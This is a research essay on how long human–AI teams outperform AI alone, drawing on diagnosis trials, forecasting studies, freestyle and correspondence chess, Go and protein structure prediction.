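The update has more evidence that dividing the work helps: teams had more synergy when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. If it holds up, many experiments have underestimated how long people can remain useful, because they had people check whole answers instead of doing the parts they did best.

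Many experiments also test people who are new to the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the data from the 2024 meta-analysis and found tentative evidence of higher synergy in studies where participants learned whether their answers were right. Explanations from the AI were associated with positive synergy when participants also got this feedback, and with negative synergy when they didn't. People may need feedback to learn which explanations to believe. The cyborg period might therefore continue among people with months of practice, even when a one-hour experiment suggests it has ended.

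Average accuracy can also hide what a person contributes, because most experiments count every error equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that if rare errors are very damaging, a person who prevents them may be worth keeping even when the team is less accurate overall.

### Diagnosis from written cases

Some of the best recent comparisons of people, AI and teams come from medicine. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE, a language model built for diagnosis, on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Twenty clinicians listed possible diagnoses without help, then revised their lists using either AMIE or a search engine and standard references.

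A second pair of trials used GPT-4 and the same set of cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the first, a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six cases in an hour, with or without the model. Compared with physicians working without GPT-4, those using it scored only two points higher, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher. In response, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, designed a version of GPT-4 to work better with doctors. It gave its own assessment, listed where this agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and criticised both. Seventy doctors used it, some before forming their own opinion and some afterwards.

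| Trial | Doctors alone | Team | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues (right diagnosis among the first ten) | 33.6% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| 2024 trial with GPT-4 (score for reasoning) | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
| Everett and colleagues (score for reasoning) | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |

AI alone had the highest score in all three. Clinicians using AMIE scored lower than AMIE alone even though they saw the images and tables in the case reports and AMIE had only the text. They typically asked AMIE just two questions per case. With its help, they added the right diagnosis to their lists in 73 cases and dropped it in 11. When only the first diagnosis counted, those who used AMIE scored 25.2%, barely better than the 24.3% for those who used search.

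The two GPT-4 trials show how much a team's performance depends on how the doctors and the AI work together. The team trailed the AI by about 14 points in the first trial and by two to five points in the second, although both trials used the same cases and scoring scheme. Everett and colleagues could not establish that the remaining gap was real, partly because they scored only 30 answers from the AI alone. Their abstract gives the AI's score as 90%, but their results section gives it as 87%. Even if the team tied the AI, the doctors would have spent more than ten minutes on each case without improving on the AI's score.

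The order of work made less difference than in the ChatGPT study that Fortune reported. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored three points higher overall, which was not statistically significant, but they did score about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. When the AI gave its opinion second, the doctor's answer seemed to influence it, judging by the transcripts, even though the researchers had told the model to analyse the case before considering that answer.

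These trials are few, and pooling them adds little precision. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. Only two could be pooled to estimate diagnostic accuracy, and the result was compatible with anything from a large loss to a thirtyfold gain over clinicians alone. In the studies that also tested AI alone, teams did not consistently beat it.

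### Radiology

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists were given 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. Some worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis by itself, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning helped most, raising accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over the radiologists who worked alone. But GPT-4 alone outperformed every group, and was right in 80% of cases when it gave its reasoning.

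The radiologists who saw the reasoning were fairly good at telling GPT-4's right diagnoses from its wrong ones. They rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses and only 6% to 9% of the right ones. Across 23 radiologists and 20 cases, that is about 64 rejections of wrong diagnoses and 22 to 34 of right ones. The group still did worse than GPT-4, so it must have corrected fewer diagnoses than it lost by rejecting right ones, which means at most about half of the 64 rejections led to the right diagnosis. The radiologists had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, so after rejecting a wrong diagnosis they still had to come up with the right one.

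The format of the AI's advice changed how often people caught its mistakes. Radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses accepted GPT-4's first choice in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. A trial that used only this format would have greatly understated the radiologists' ability to supervise AI.

GPT-4's lead in this experiment was measured on 20 published cases, some of which it could have seen in training. To check for this, Spitzer and colleagues asked it to continue shortened case descriptions, and its continuations bore little resemblance to the originals.

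AI's lead is less clear on more routine images. According to *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, AI alone is not consistently better than experienced radiologists at finding fractures, especially subtle or complex ones. Readers who use AI miss fewer fractures than readers who don't, usually with few extra false alarms. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* also found more consistent evidence for assisted readers than for AI alone. These results fit the 2024 meta-analysis's findings for work in which AI hasn't clearly overtaken specialists, and suggest that fracture detection may still be in its cyborg period. However, most of this evidence concerns augmentation.

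The same review includes a randomised trial of breast cancer screening. With AI, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and their workload fell by 44%. The trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it cannot show whether radiologists with AI do better than AI alone.

Trials with real patients rarely include an AI-only group, because that would leave patients' care to the software. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 2,000 consultations and found that clinicians with AI were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan than those without it. Like the screening trial, this is good evidence that AI helps people in practice. The evidence that AI does better alone comes mostly from written cases, where a doctor cannot examine the patient or ask another question.

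Other studies compare AI with people but don't test teams. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. This comparison doesn't show whether doctors using the model would have scored above 67%.

### Predicting which ventures will raise money

Outside medicine, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared predictions by people and AI about 30 technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. Language models, 346 managers and three investors with business-school training predicted which projects would raise the most, using the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. The researchers registered the predictions before anyone knew the results.

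The main measure was the correlation between the predicted ranking and the real one, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is what guessing would produce on average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74. The best of the three investors scored 0.45, the managers' combined ranking 0.19, and the worst investor 0.04. When the researchers combined Gemini's ranking with the best investor's, it scored 0.67, better than the investor alone but worse than Gemini alone.

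The investor and Gemini were a team only in the sense that their forecasts were averaged. Neither saw the other's reasoning, and Csaszar and colleagues note that the result does not rule out gains from working together. Simple averaging also gives a weaker forecaster as much influence as a stronger one, so better weights might have helped.

A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the best investor had almost nothing to add to Gemini's ranking. If an equal mix of the two rankings scored 0.67, the correlation between them was about 0.58. The investor was 0.61 times as accurate as Gemini (0.45 divided by 0.74). By the condition from Steyvers and colleagues, the investor could add little because this ratio only just exceeds the correlation. Even with the best possible weights, the combined ranking would have scored less than 0.001 higher than Gemini alone. This calculation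 treats rank correlations as ordinary ones, and with 30 projects all the figures are uncertain. The overlap is unsurprising because everyone had read the same summaries.

A second AI was a slightly better partner. Combining Gemini with GPT-5 Mini gave 0.77, but the gain over Gemini alone was not significant.

People did much better when the researchers measured the money raised by the top five picks instead of judging the whole ranking. The managers' top five projects raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects, compared with 50% for the best investor's choices. Eleven of the AI models scored above 83%, so the managers were about level with the leading models. This measure depends heavily on finding the few projects that raised most of the money. Whether AI had overtaken people in this task therefore depends on whether the investor needs a complete ranking or just a few winners.

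### Where teams still win

In some recent experiments with language models, human–AI teams have done better than either member did without the other. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), the task was to decide how much stock to order. A conventional algorithm's recommendation went to a person, to a language model, or to a language model that then advised a person. Averaged over three scenarios, the person advised by the language model scored 0.534, about 10% more than the better of the other two arrangements, which scored 0.484.

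People can also be better partners for AI than other AI systems are. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) compared groups on a creative search task. Groups of a single AI model scored about 65, groups that mixed two models scored 72.8, and groups that mixed people and AI scored 87.8. Mixing AI models helped, but much less than including people did. In the Kickstarter result, by contrast, a second AI was the better partner.

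### Estimating how long a period lasts

An experiment in which the team beats both members can't show when the cyborg period began or how long it will last. If the AI alone does best, the experiment can't show whether there was an earlier cyborg period. AMIE was already 25 points ahead of unassisted clinicians when McDuff and colleagues tested it, so a cyborg period may have passed unmeasured or been skipped.

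Ordering different tasks by how far ahead the AI is also does not show how any one task changed over time, because bird images and hotel reviews are not early and late stages of the same work. The difference between the two groups in the 2024 meta-analysis suggests where a typical period might end, but the period in a particular domain could end much earlier or later.

Slow publication also means that results can be out of date when they appear. The radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues was published in April 2026 but tested GPT-4, a 2023 model. In the first illustration, with errors halving every year, the team would lose its lead about 2.4 years after AI overtook people, which is shorter than that three-year delay. A paper could therefore report a successful team in a domain that had already entered its AI period. Reports that AI beat the team go out of date more slowly, because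 better models extend the AI's lead unless the team improves too. *AutoAnalysis* updates itself as new papers appear, but it accepts only peer-reviewed work, so it has the same delay.

The calculation made for the seven clinical studies can be repeated for any experiment that reports how often people corrected the AI's wrong answers and how often they spoilt its right ones. It gives a rough forecast, measured in halvings of the error rate. Converting that forecast into years also requires an estimate of how fast AI is improving at the task.

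To measure this directly, researchers would have to give the same task to similar people with each new generation of AI, starting before AI matched people at the task. Each time, they would have to look for the best way for people and AI to work together, and give people long enough to learn the new model's weaknesses. Otherwise, the team might appear to have lost its lead when it was only using methods designed for an older system.

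## How long did human–computer teams stay ahead in chess?

Human–computer teams stayed ahead in chess for anywhere from two years to more than twenty, depending on which events mark the start and end of that period. Chess has an unusually long record of people, computers and teams competing at the same task. In "freestyle" tournaments, which began in earnest in 2005, chess programs ("engines") could play alone against people using engines, under the same rules. Teams clearly did best in 2005, but their lead was thin in 2007 and had almost disappeared by 2017.

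### From Deep Blue to two amateurs

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, it was the first computer to defeat a reigning champion under standard tournament time controls. But a six-game match doesn't prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* gives 2006 as the year when the highest machine rating passed the highest human one.

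Kasparov responded to his defeat by promoting "Advanced Chess", in which each player uses a computer to examine possible moves. History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event* describes the first match, which he played against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. The match ended 3–3, and Kasparov won a play-off held without computers. A year later, as The Independent reported, Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 in the same format. Both sides in these matches were human–computer teams, so the results could not show whether such a team was better than a computer alone.

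The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008, known as the PAL/CSS tournaments, on a server run by the German company ChessBase. Entrants could use any computers, programs or human advisers they liked. The first tournament, in June 2005, included two entries from Hydra, a machine with special chess hardware and up to 32 processors, and neither reached the quarter-finals. With four entrants left, the organisers tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer.

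Four days later, two amateurs won the tournament. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified them as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen from New Hampshire, who were rated 1685 and 1398. They used three ordinary computers and four engines. In the final, they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who worked with computers and a colleague rated above 2600, by 2.5 points to 1.5. Some of their opponents were rated 1,000 points higher than they were. Under chess's Elo rating system, someone that much weaker would normally score about one point in 300 games.

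The amateurs were probably at least as good at using engines as the grandmasters were. Luck could easily have affected the result of a four-game final, but the amateurs had also come through a qualifying event and the main tournament.

### A thin lead by 2007

Engines playing alone did better when games were faster. The second tournament, in spring 2006, had faster time controls, and four of its eight finalists were engines without human partners. For the third, the organisers gave each player 60 minutes plus 15 seconds per move, so that people would have more time to analyse.

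Even at that slower pace, an engine playing alone won the main stage of the sixth tournament in June 2007. Nickel (2007), in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, reported that Sujay Jagannathan had entered the engine Rybka, running on 32 processors, as "Mission Control". It scored 6.5 out of 8 without losing a game. Five of the ten qualifiers for the final were engines playing alone. About half of the 112 entrants had let an engine play automatically, so engines alone and centaurs were about equally likely to qualify. One of the five qualifying centaurs, Dennis Breder, had found time to play at most two of his games as a centaur.

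Hardware explains part of Mission Control's success, since other high-end entries had only four or eight processors. But hardware was not enough by itself. Jagannathan had finished second to last in the final of the previous tournament with a slightly slower version of the same machine. He blamed engine bugs, lost connections and a bad move in his opening book (the file of prepared opening moves that an engine follows).

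The first known win by an engine alone in an open freestyle event came in the main stage of the June 2007 tournament. An engine may have done it earlier, because an unidentified entrant won the main stage of the second tournament in March 2006 with 7.5 points out of 8. The finals decided the championship, and no engine alone had won a final by June 2007. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that centaurs took first place in all eight tournaments.

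Centaurs may have done better in finals because they had time to prepare. In the main stage, players learned their next opponent at short notice, whereas finalists knew all their opponents in advance. Nickel (2014) wrote in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that centaurs had a larger advantage in tournaments where everyone played everyone else, because they could choose openings and analyse critical positions beforehand. By 2007, much of a person's contribution may therefore have come before the game began.

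Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist, compared the moves themselves in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He used Stockfish 4, an engine released in August 2013, to assess 850 performances from the PAL/CSS tournaments and 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. Freestyle entrants had 85 of the 100 best results for how often a player chose the same move as Stockfish. They did slightly worse than the engines on his other two measures, the average value lost per move and the same loss adjusted for how one-sided the position was.

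The engines' lead on the two error measures came from a series of test matches with much longer games, in which each side had two hours for its first 40 moves. Regan was therefore partly comparing the benefit of adding a person with the benefit of adding computing time, as in the budget test. His freestyle group also included engines that had entered alone, which would make any difference between centaurs and engines look smaller.

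Regan had used Rybka 3 to evaluate the moves in an earlier version of the study, but many freestyle teams had played with older versions of Rybka, which could have biased the results. Switching to Stockfish 4 reduced that problem. Stockfish usually spent less than 20 seconds on a move, far less than the players had, but Regan argued that this was enough to detect differences in overall quality.

### What the person contributed

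Being good at chess seems to have helped centaurs very little. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared 112 players' results in official centaur or engine tournaments with their ordinary games between 2000 and 2017. In ordinary games, a player rated 183 points higher (one standard deviation) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games, a higher rating did not make winning more likely and only very slightly reduced the risk of losing.

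The engine's rating made no measurable difference either, probably because anyone could get a strong engine cheaply or for free. But players whose record in earlier centaur games was one standard deviation better were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win. So some people worked with engines better than others, and the difference persisted from one tournament to the next.

Krakowski and colleagues found no relationship between this centaur skill and ordinary chess skill. In engine games, where people choose and tune the engine but let it pick the moves, the relationship was negative, but this result was based on only 84 observations and was not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.06). Both estimates follow the same players over time, so they show only that players did not become better centaurs as their own ratings rose. Ratings had almost no effect on centaur results, which is stronger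 evidence that weak players could do as well as strong ones.

Centaurs played other centaurs in these games, so the evidence doesn't show that centaurs were better than engines. It does suggest what a person could add. Nickel's list includes managing the clock, deciding which lines to analyse more deeply, comparing engines, and choosing between moves that an engine rates as equal.

A game from 2014 shows how much could depend on which engine a player trusted. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, could have given check with his queen, but several engines rated the resulting position as a draw or close to it. He chose an equal endgame instead. While Günes was thinking, his opponent, William Fuller, saw with the engine Komodo that the check was strong. In tests after the game, Stockfish took three minutes to find the winning move, while Houdini, another popular engine, took 80 minutes to rate it even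 slightly above the alternatives.

In Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*, the economist Tyler Cowen writes that the person's role was usually to decide which program to follow when programs disagreed, and that engines had long since become too strong for this to be worthwhile. He adds that programs now make these choices too. Researchers at Google DeepMind combined up to ten systems based on the company's chess program AlphaZero, each trained for a different strategy. The combination played better than AlphaZero alone, partly because it could switch to another system when one got stuck.

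### From a small lead to almost none

The next large test was the Freestyle Battle of 2014, in which 30 invited entrants played one another over 29 rounds. After 18 rounds, its director, Nickel, counted the games between centaurs and engines. The centaurs had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13, a score of 55.7%, equivalent to a lead of about 40 Elo points. If the two groups had been equally strong, luck would have produced a split at least this uneven about one time in ten.

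The centaurs had also played White, who moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored about 65% with White and 44% with Black, so they would have scored about 54% if they had played each colour equally often.

The centaurs' lead came entirely from games against the weaker engine entries, in which they scored 58%. The other 30 of the 96 games were against the strongest engine entry, Cryptic, a private engine on powerful hardware. The centaurs won four of these, lost four and drew 22, so the average centaur in 2014 was only level with Cryptic. The best centaurs may still have been ahead. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) gives the winner's score as 20.5 points out of 29, one point more than the runner-up. The winner was a team of four people, and the runner-up was Alvin Alcala, who played as a centaur.

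Alcala exploited the predictability of engines. Ang (2014), in *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*, reprints his notes on a win against Akhtar, an entry that played automatically. Another player had already beaten Akhtar with a particular opening, so Alcala prepared it too, with a blocked pawn structure he thought engines did not understand. Akhtar varied its moves slightly, but the plan still worked. Ang concluded that man plus machine would still beat machine, though perhaps not for ever.

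People also lost points that an engine alone would have kept. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (Molina, 2014) lists five games from the tournament in which a blunder clearly changed the result. In three of them someone had entered the wrong move, and in a fourth an engine bug caused the blunder. Engines playing alone also saved time, because they replied immediately from their opening books and kept calculating during the opponent's turn. In the override condition, slips and delays raise f, the share of right answers that people spoil, even when a person's judgement is excellent.

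By 2017, engines alone had caught up. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, Juan Molina, a Spanish player who competes as Ozymandias, analysed a $20,000 freestyle tournament that was still under way. Two engine-only entries, Zor and Soloman, led with 11.5 points from 20 games, while the best three centaurs (human–computer teams) had 11. Half a point in 20 games means very little, and the tournament's records were wrong about whether some entrants were centaurs or engines. One of the three centaurs, Thomas A. Anderson, later wrote that only the tie-break rules had kept him in third place.

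The players disagreed about whether people still added anything. After the tournament, Ozymandias, in *$20,000 ICUC*, wrote that centaurs still played better than engines, but by such a small margin that the choice had become a question of style. Jef Kaan, in the same discussion, said he did better as a centaur because he could use his own opening analysis and work around weaknesses in Stockfish. Thomas Zipproth, who develops an opening book for engines, thought the best engines already played almost without mistakes. By his account, most wins came from errors in opening books or from games against weak entrants, some of whom were centaurs.

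### The draws in correspondence chess

Correspondence chess gives people much more time to contribute, because players have days to consider a move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines, so its world championship is in effect a contest between human–computer teams.

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd championship, describes what a person could once do there in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In one game, engines and a published book favoured a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame. Edwards found a different move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the engines to calculate. In 2017, he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a new twelfth move that appeared to lose a piece and whose strength became clear only several moves later. Anand reached the same position a month after the game ended and played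 something else.

These overrides of strong engines succeeded ten years after Mission Control's win. Edwards wrote in 2023 that people could still outdo the available software two years earlier, but that neural-network engines had changed this. He took his own title with only two wins, one of them due to a clerical error.

No game in the 33rd final was won on the board. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records that the final ran from November 2022 to August 2025 and that 126 of its 136 games were draws. The other ten were awarded as wins after one of the 17 players, the former world champion Aleksandr Dronov, died. The ten players who received those points shared the title, finishing ahead of the six who had drawn with Dronov.

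One interpretation of this record is that people no longer add anything. The players all have the same engines, game databases and tables of solved endgames. If none of them usefully overrides the engines' advice, the results will be those of nearly identical engines playing each other.

The other reading is that play is now so close to perfect that no contribution would show in the results. With best play, chess is probably a draw, and a better player can't beat an opponent who makes no serious mistakes. Draws had risen from about 67% of games in the 2014 freestyle tournament to 89% in the 2017 one. Better hardware was also helping less, because ordinary computers, as Nickel noted in 2014, already played many endgames without error. If neither a person nor a faster computer can turn draws into wins, the lack of wins is weak evidence that the person adds nothing.

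One of Edwards's games from the 32nd final supports this second reading. His long-term plan was to force Black's pawns forward, and after 37 moves of manoeuvring the first part had worked. But he calculated that the next step would take more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and after 50 such moves the opponent can claim a draw. He tried something else, and the game was drawn. His plan may have been better than anything his engines suggested, but it didn't change the result.

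Play has not always been this close to perfect. When Edwards used neural-network engines to check his old correspondence games, he found serious errors in almost all of them. People had room to contribute then, and his wins show that he sometimes did.

Both readings put correspondence chess in its AI period if game results are the measure, because a person who finds better moves without winning more games adds nothing to the score. The final doesn't show which reading is right, since every entrant was a person with engines and no engine played alone. A better test would start games from openings that favour one side and enter some engines alone. Zipproth suggested something similar in 2017, with set openings such as the King's Gambit, though his aim was to reduce draws.

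The draws have not driven everyone away. Entries to the federation's tournaments for earning titles rose by 6% in 2024, although Tani could find only 15 players for the 34th final instead of 17, and proposed postponing the 35th because of the same shortage. People play chess for enjoyment, and organisers can ban engines. Chess is therefore useful evidence about how AI overtakes human–AI teams in performance, but not much about when employers would stop using people.

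### Could a much weaker partner still help?

Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulated teams to study whether a weaker player can improve a stronger one. One partner was Maia, a program trained on human games to play like a person rated 1900. The other was Leela, a neural network trained by playing against itself. Neither program searched ahead. When they disagreed on a move, a "manager" chose between their two moves. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish.

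In the first experiment, the two partners were about equally strong. The table shows their scores, counting a draw as half a win.

| Player or team | Score against Stockfish |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Team, with a stronger version of Stockfish as manager | 48–50% |
| Team, with a network trained on game results as manager | 54% |
| Team, with an "oracle" as manager | 80% |

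Choosing at random gave a score between those of the two partners, so the gains came from choosing well. The strongest Stockfish manager would have scored 94% playing its own moves, but it raised the team's score to only about 50%. Shoresh and Loewenstein explain that it evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, when Maia and Leela had to. The trained network did better without being taught the rules of chess or shown the two suggested moves. It had learned which partner to choose in each kind of position.

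This partly fits the finding by Krakowski and colleagues that centaur skill differs from chess skill. But the trained network had learned to attend more to pieces under attack, which suggests it had learned some chess. Shoresh and Loewenstein therefore doubt that a person who knows nothing about chess could be a good centaur.

They then kept Maia the same and paired it with three successively stronger versions of Leela. The Stockfish manager and the trained network still produced synergy with the first version, but not with the two stronger ones. With those two, only the oracle still beat Leela playing alone, and it rarely chose Maia's moves. Maia could still help, but in so few positions that the other managers could not find them. Shi and colleagues had the same problem with their selection rules.

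The oracle's results overstate how much a real centaur could gain. The oracle chose each move by simulating how the game would continue, with full information about how both partners and the opponent would play. Some of its gains may therefore have come from anticipating this particular opponent's mistakes. The players were also far weaker than the engines in modern correspondence chess, which leave much less room for improvement. The simulation shows that a weaker partner can be useful, but not that people could still help today's best engines.

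### Why estimates of the period's length differ

The tournaments support several estimates of how long the cyborg period lasted, depending on the events used to mark its start and end.

| Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First PAL/CSS tournament, 2005 | Engine alone wins a main stage, 2007 | 2 years |
| First Advanced Chess match, 1998 | Last PAL/CSS tournament, 2008 | 10 years |
| Top machine rating passes top human rating, 2006 | Engines about level with the best centaurs, 2017 | 11 years |
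| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | Engines about level with the best centaurs, 2017 | 20 years |
| First Advanced Chess match, 1998 | Edwards's date for correspondence chess, about 2021 | 23 years |

The date when human–computer teams first took the lead is uncertain because nobody held a large open contest between them and engines before 2005. A grandmaster with a good engine might have outplayed both Kasparov and Deep Blue in 1997 or earlier.

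The two-year estimate is probably too short, since centaurs kept winning the finals after June 2007 and were still slightly ahead of most engines in 2014. The 23-year estimate applies only to games in which people have days to think. Engines caught up sooner in faster games, where people have less time to contribute. A single figure for chess therefore combines periods of different lengths.

The writer Gwern Branwen gave one of the best-known estimates in a comment reposted on LessWrong as *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018). He thought the centaur era had lasted "barely a decade", and would have been shorter still if anyone had seriously continued research on computer chess after Deep Blue, or if the centaur tournaments had kept running. More research would have made engines stronger sooner, and more tournaments might have shown earlier that engines had caught up.

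Even the ten-year estimate is longer than the experiments in the previous section would suggest. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, teams did worse than the AI alone in tasks where the AI was better than people. In chess, the top machine rating passed the top human rating in 2006, but centaurs still scored slightly more than half the points against engines eight years later. Freestyle players had advantages that most participants in experiments lack. They chose their own tools, practised for years, and learned from the result of every game whether their methods worked.

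## Did Go and protein structure prediction skip the cyborg period?

Go and protein structure prediction are the two strongest candidates for having skipped the cyborg period, because AI overtook the best experts in both within a few years. The record rules out a skip for protein structure prediction as a whole, because experts working with software beat automatic software for much of the quarter-century before the breakthrough of 2020. In some parts of the field, they still did in 2024. We can't tell from the known results whether Go skipped the period or had a very short one.

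### Nineteen months in Go

In October 2015, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion at Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. It was the first program to beat a professional without a handicap. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In May 2017, 19 months after beating Fan, it won a three-game match against Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. In October 2017, DeepMind revealed a later version that had learned only by playing against itself. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that this version won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten Ke.

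Three games are too few to prove that AlphaGo was the stronger player, so Grace combines the two results. If the May version would win more than 11% of its games against Ke, the October version should win more than half. Grace therefore dates superhuman Go to 2017, about 30 years after programs passed the level of human beginners.

Under the Elo system, 89 wins in 100 games correspond to a lead of about 360 points. In the 2014 chess tournament, centaurs led engines by about 40 points. If a professional had added 40 points to the May version of AlphaGo, the team would still have been about 320 points weaker than the October version, which was five months newer, and would have scored about 13% against it.

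In a fair test, the team would also have the newest version, so the only question would be whether a professional could improve on its moves. Kulveit and Hadshar assumed that people once could, but others have suggested that any cyborg period in Go was tiny. A commenter on *Cyborg Periods* quoted the podcaster Sam Harris giving a figure of fifteen days, but was unsure whether Harris meant Go or chess. Neither side gave results from human–AI teams.

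DeepMind once paired people with AlphaGo. At the event where Ke lost, two professionals played each other, each alternating moves with an AlphaGo teammate. Both sides were teams, so the game could not show whether a team was better than AlphaGo alone. Unlike chess centaurs, the professionals also had to choose half of their team's moves themselves, even when AlphaGo would have chosen better ones.

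Chess players could test centaurs against engines because anyone could buy a strong engine and run it at home. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so between 2015 and 2017 nobody else could enter it in a freestyle tournament. By the time the public had programs of similar strength, AI was far ahead of professionals. The lack of a Go centaur champion from those years is therefore weak evidence that humans could not have improved the AI's play.

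The theory doesn't settle the matter either. Amin and colleagues' argument about overlapping evidence favours a skip in Go, but it applies equally to chess, where centaurs stayed slightly ahead of engines that were already better than people. If Go professionals could have helped a program slightly better than they were, AlphaGo improved so fast that they would have had only months to do it, and a good team may take longer than that to organise. Weaker programs might also have helped professionals before 2015, for example by checking whether a group of stones could escape, in which case the cyborg period would have started earlier.

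### The player who beat the best programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers found a serious weakness in the top Go programs by training other programs to beat them. The attacker sets up a small group of stones and lures its opponent into building a ring around it. The attacker then surrounds the ring and captures it because the opponent doesn't defend it in time.

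One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method and used it to beat KataGo and Leela Zero, two programs that top professionals normally can't beat. Both ran at 100,000 "visits", a measure of how much a program searches before each move. The researcher also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go Server, and beat it even after giving it a nine-stone head start, a handicap a master might give a novice.

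These wins did not make the researcher the best Go player in the world. A top professional would presumably have beaten the researcher in an ordinary game but lost to the programs the researcher had beaten. When results are circular like this, beating the best AI doesn't prove that a person or team is better at the game overall. Alvin Alcala's prepared win over a chess engine in 2014 was similar.

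The wins are also ambiguous evidence for human–AI teams. People and computers did work together, since researchers designed the search that found the weakness and a person then understood it well enough to use it. But the attacking programs could already beat KataGo without a person choosing the moves, so the person's success mainly shows that the weakness was simple enough to learn.

Defence provides a stronger case for teams. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) notes that people can easily handle the positions that confuse the programs. A person sitting beside KataGo could therefore accept nearly all its moves and intervene only when a ring was in danger. In terms of the override condition, c would be high and f very low. Such a partner would be valuable almost only against an opponent who knew the trick, so whether Go is in its AI period depends partly on who is playing.

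Later defences helped but did not remove the weakness. After KataGo's developer trained the program on positions from the attacks, the researchers retrained their attacker, which won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, the developer added positions from that attack. Another attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring, then won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits. Attackers had won more often than this against the original KataGo.

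### A contest with and without people

Protein structure prediction has a regular contest between automatic systems and people using them, which Go lacked. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Measuring the shape is expensive, so researchers try to predict it from the amino acid sequence.

Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested these calculations every two years. Laboratories that are about to publish a protein's structure first give the organisers its sequence. Research groups then submit up to five predictions while the structure is still unpublished, so they can't look it up. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structure.

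Groups enter either as "servers" or as "human" groups. According to *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, servers must run without human help and respond within 72 hours. Human groups get two weeks for most proteins and can study the servers' predictions before submitting their own. If human groups only tie with the servers despite these advantages, their experts have probably added little.

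CASP has no score for people without computers, because nobody can work out a protein's structure unaided. It only compares software running on its own with people using software.

For much of CASP's history, human input improved predictions. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods with human input used to perform better than automated servers. Even amateurs could help through Foldit, an online game released in 2008 in which players adjusted the shape of a protein on screen while software scored the result. In 2011, players produced a model of a monkey virus enzyme that was accurate enough for researchers to solve its structure from X-ray data, after other attempts had failed.

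By the definition used here, protein structure prediction was therefore in a cyborg period long before AlphaFold. Someone who doesn't count the older software as AI would start counting later, perhaps in 2018, when DeepMind's first AlphaFold won CASP. On that view, the field had a cyborg period only if experts could still improve on AI after the breakthrough.

### What people added to AlphaFold 2

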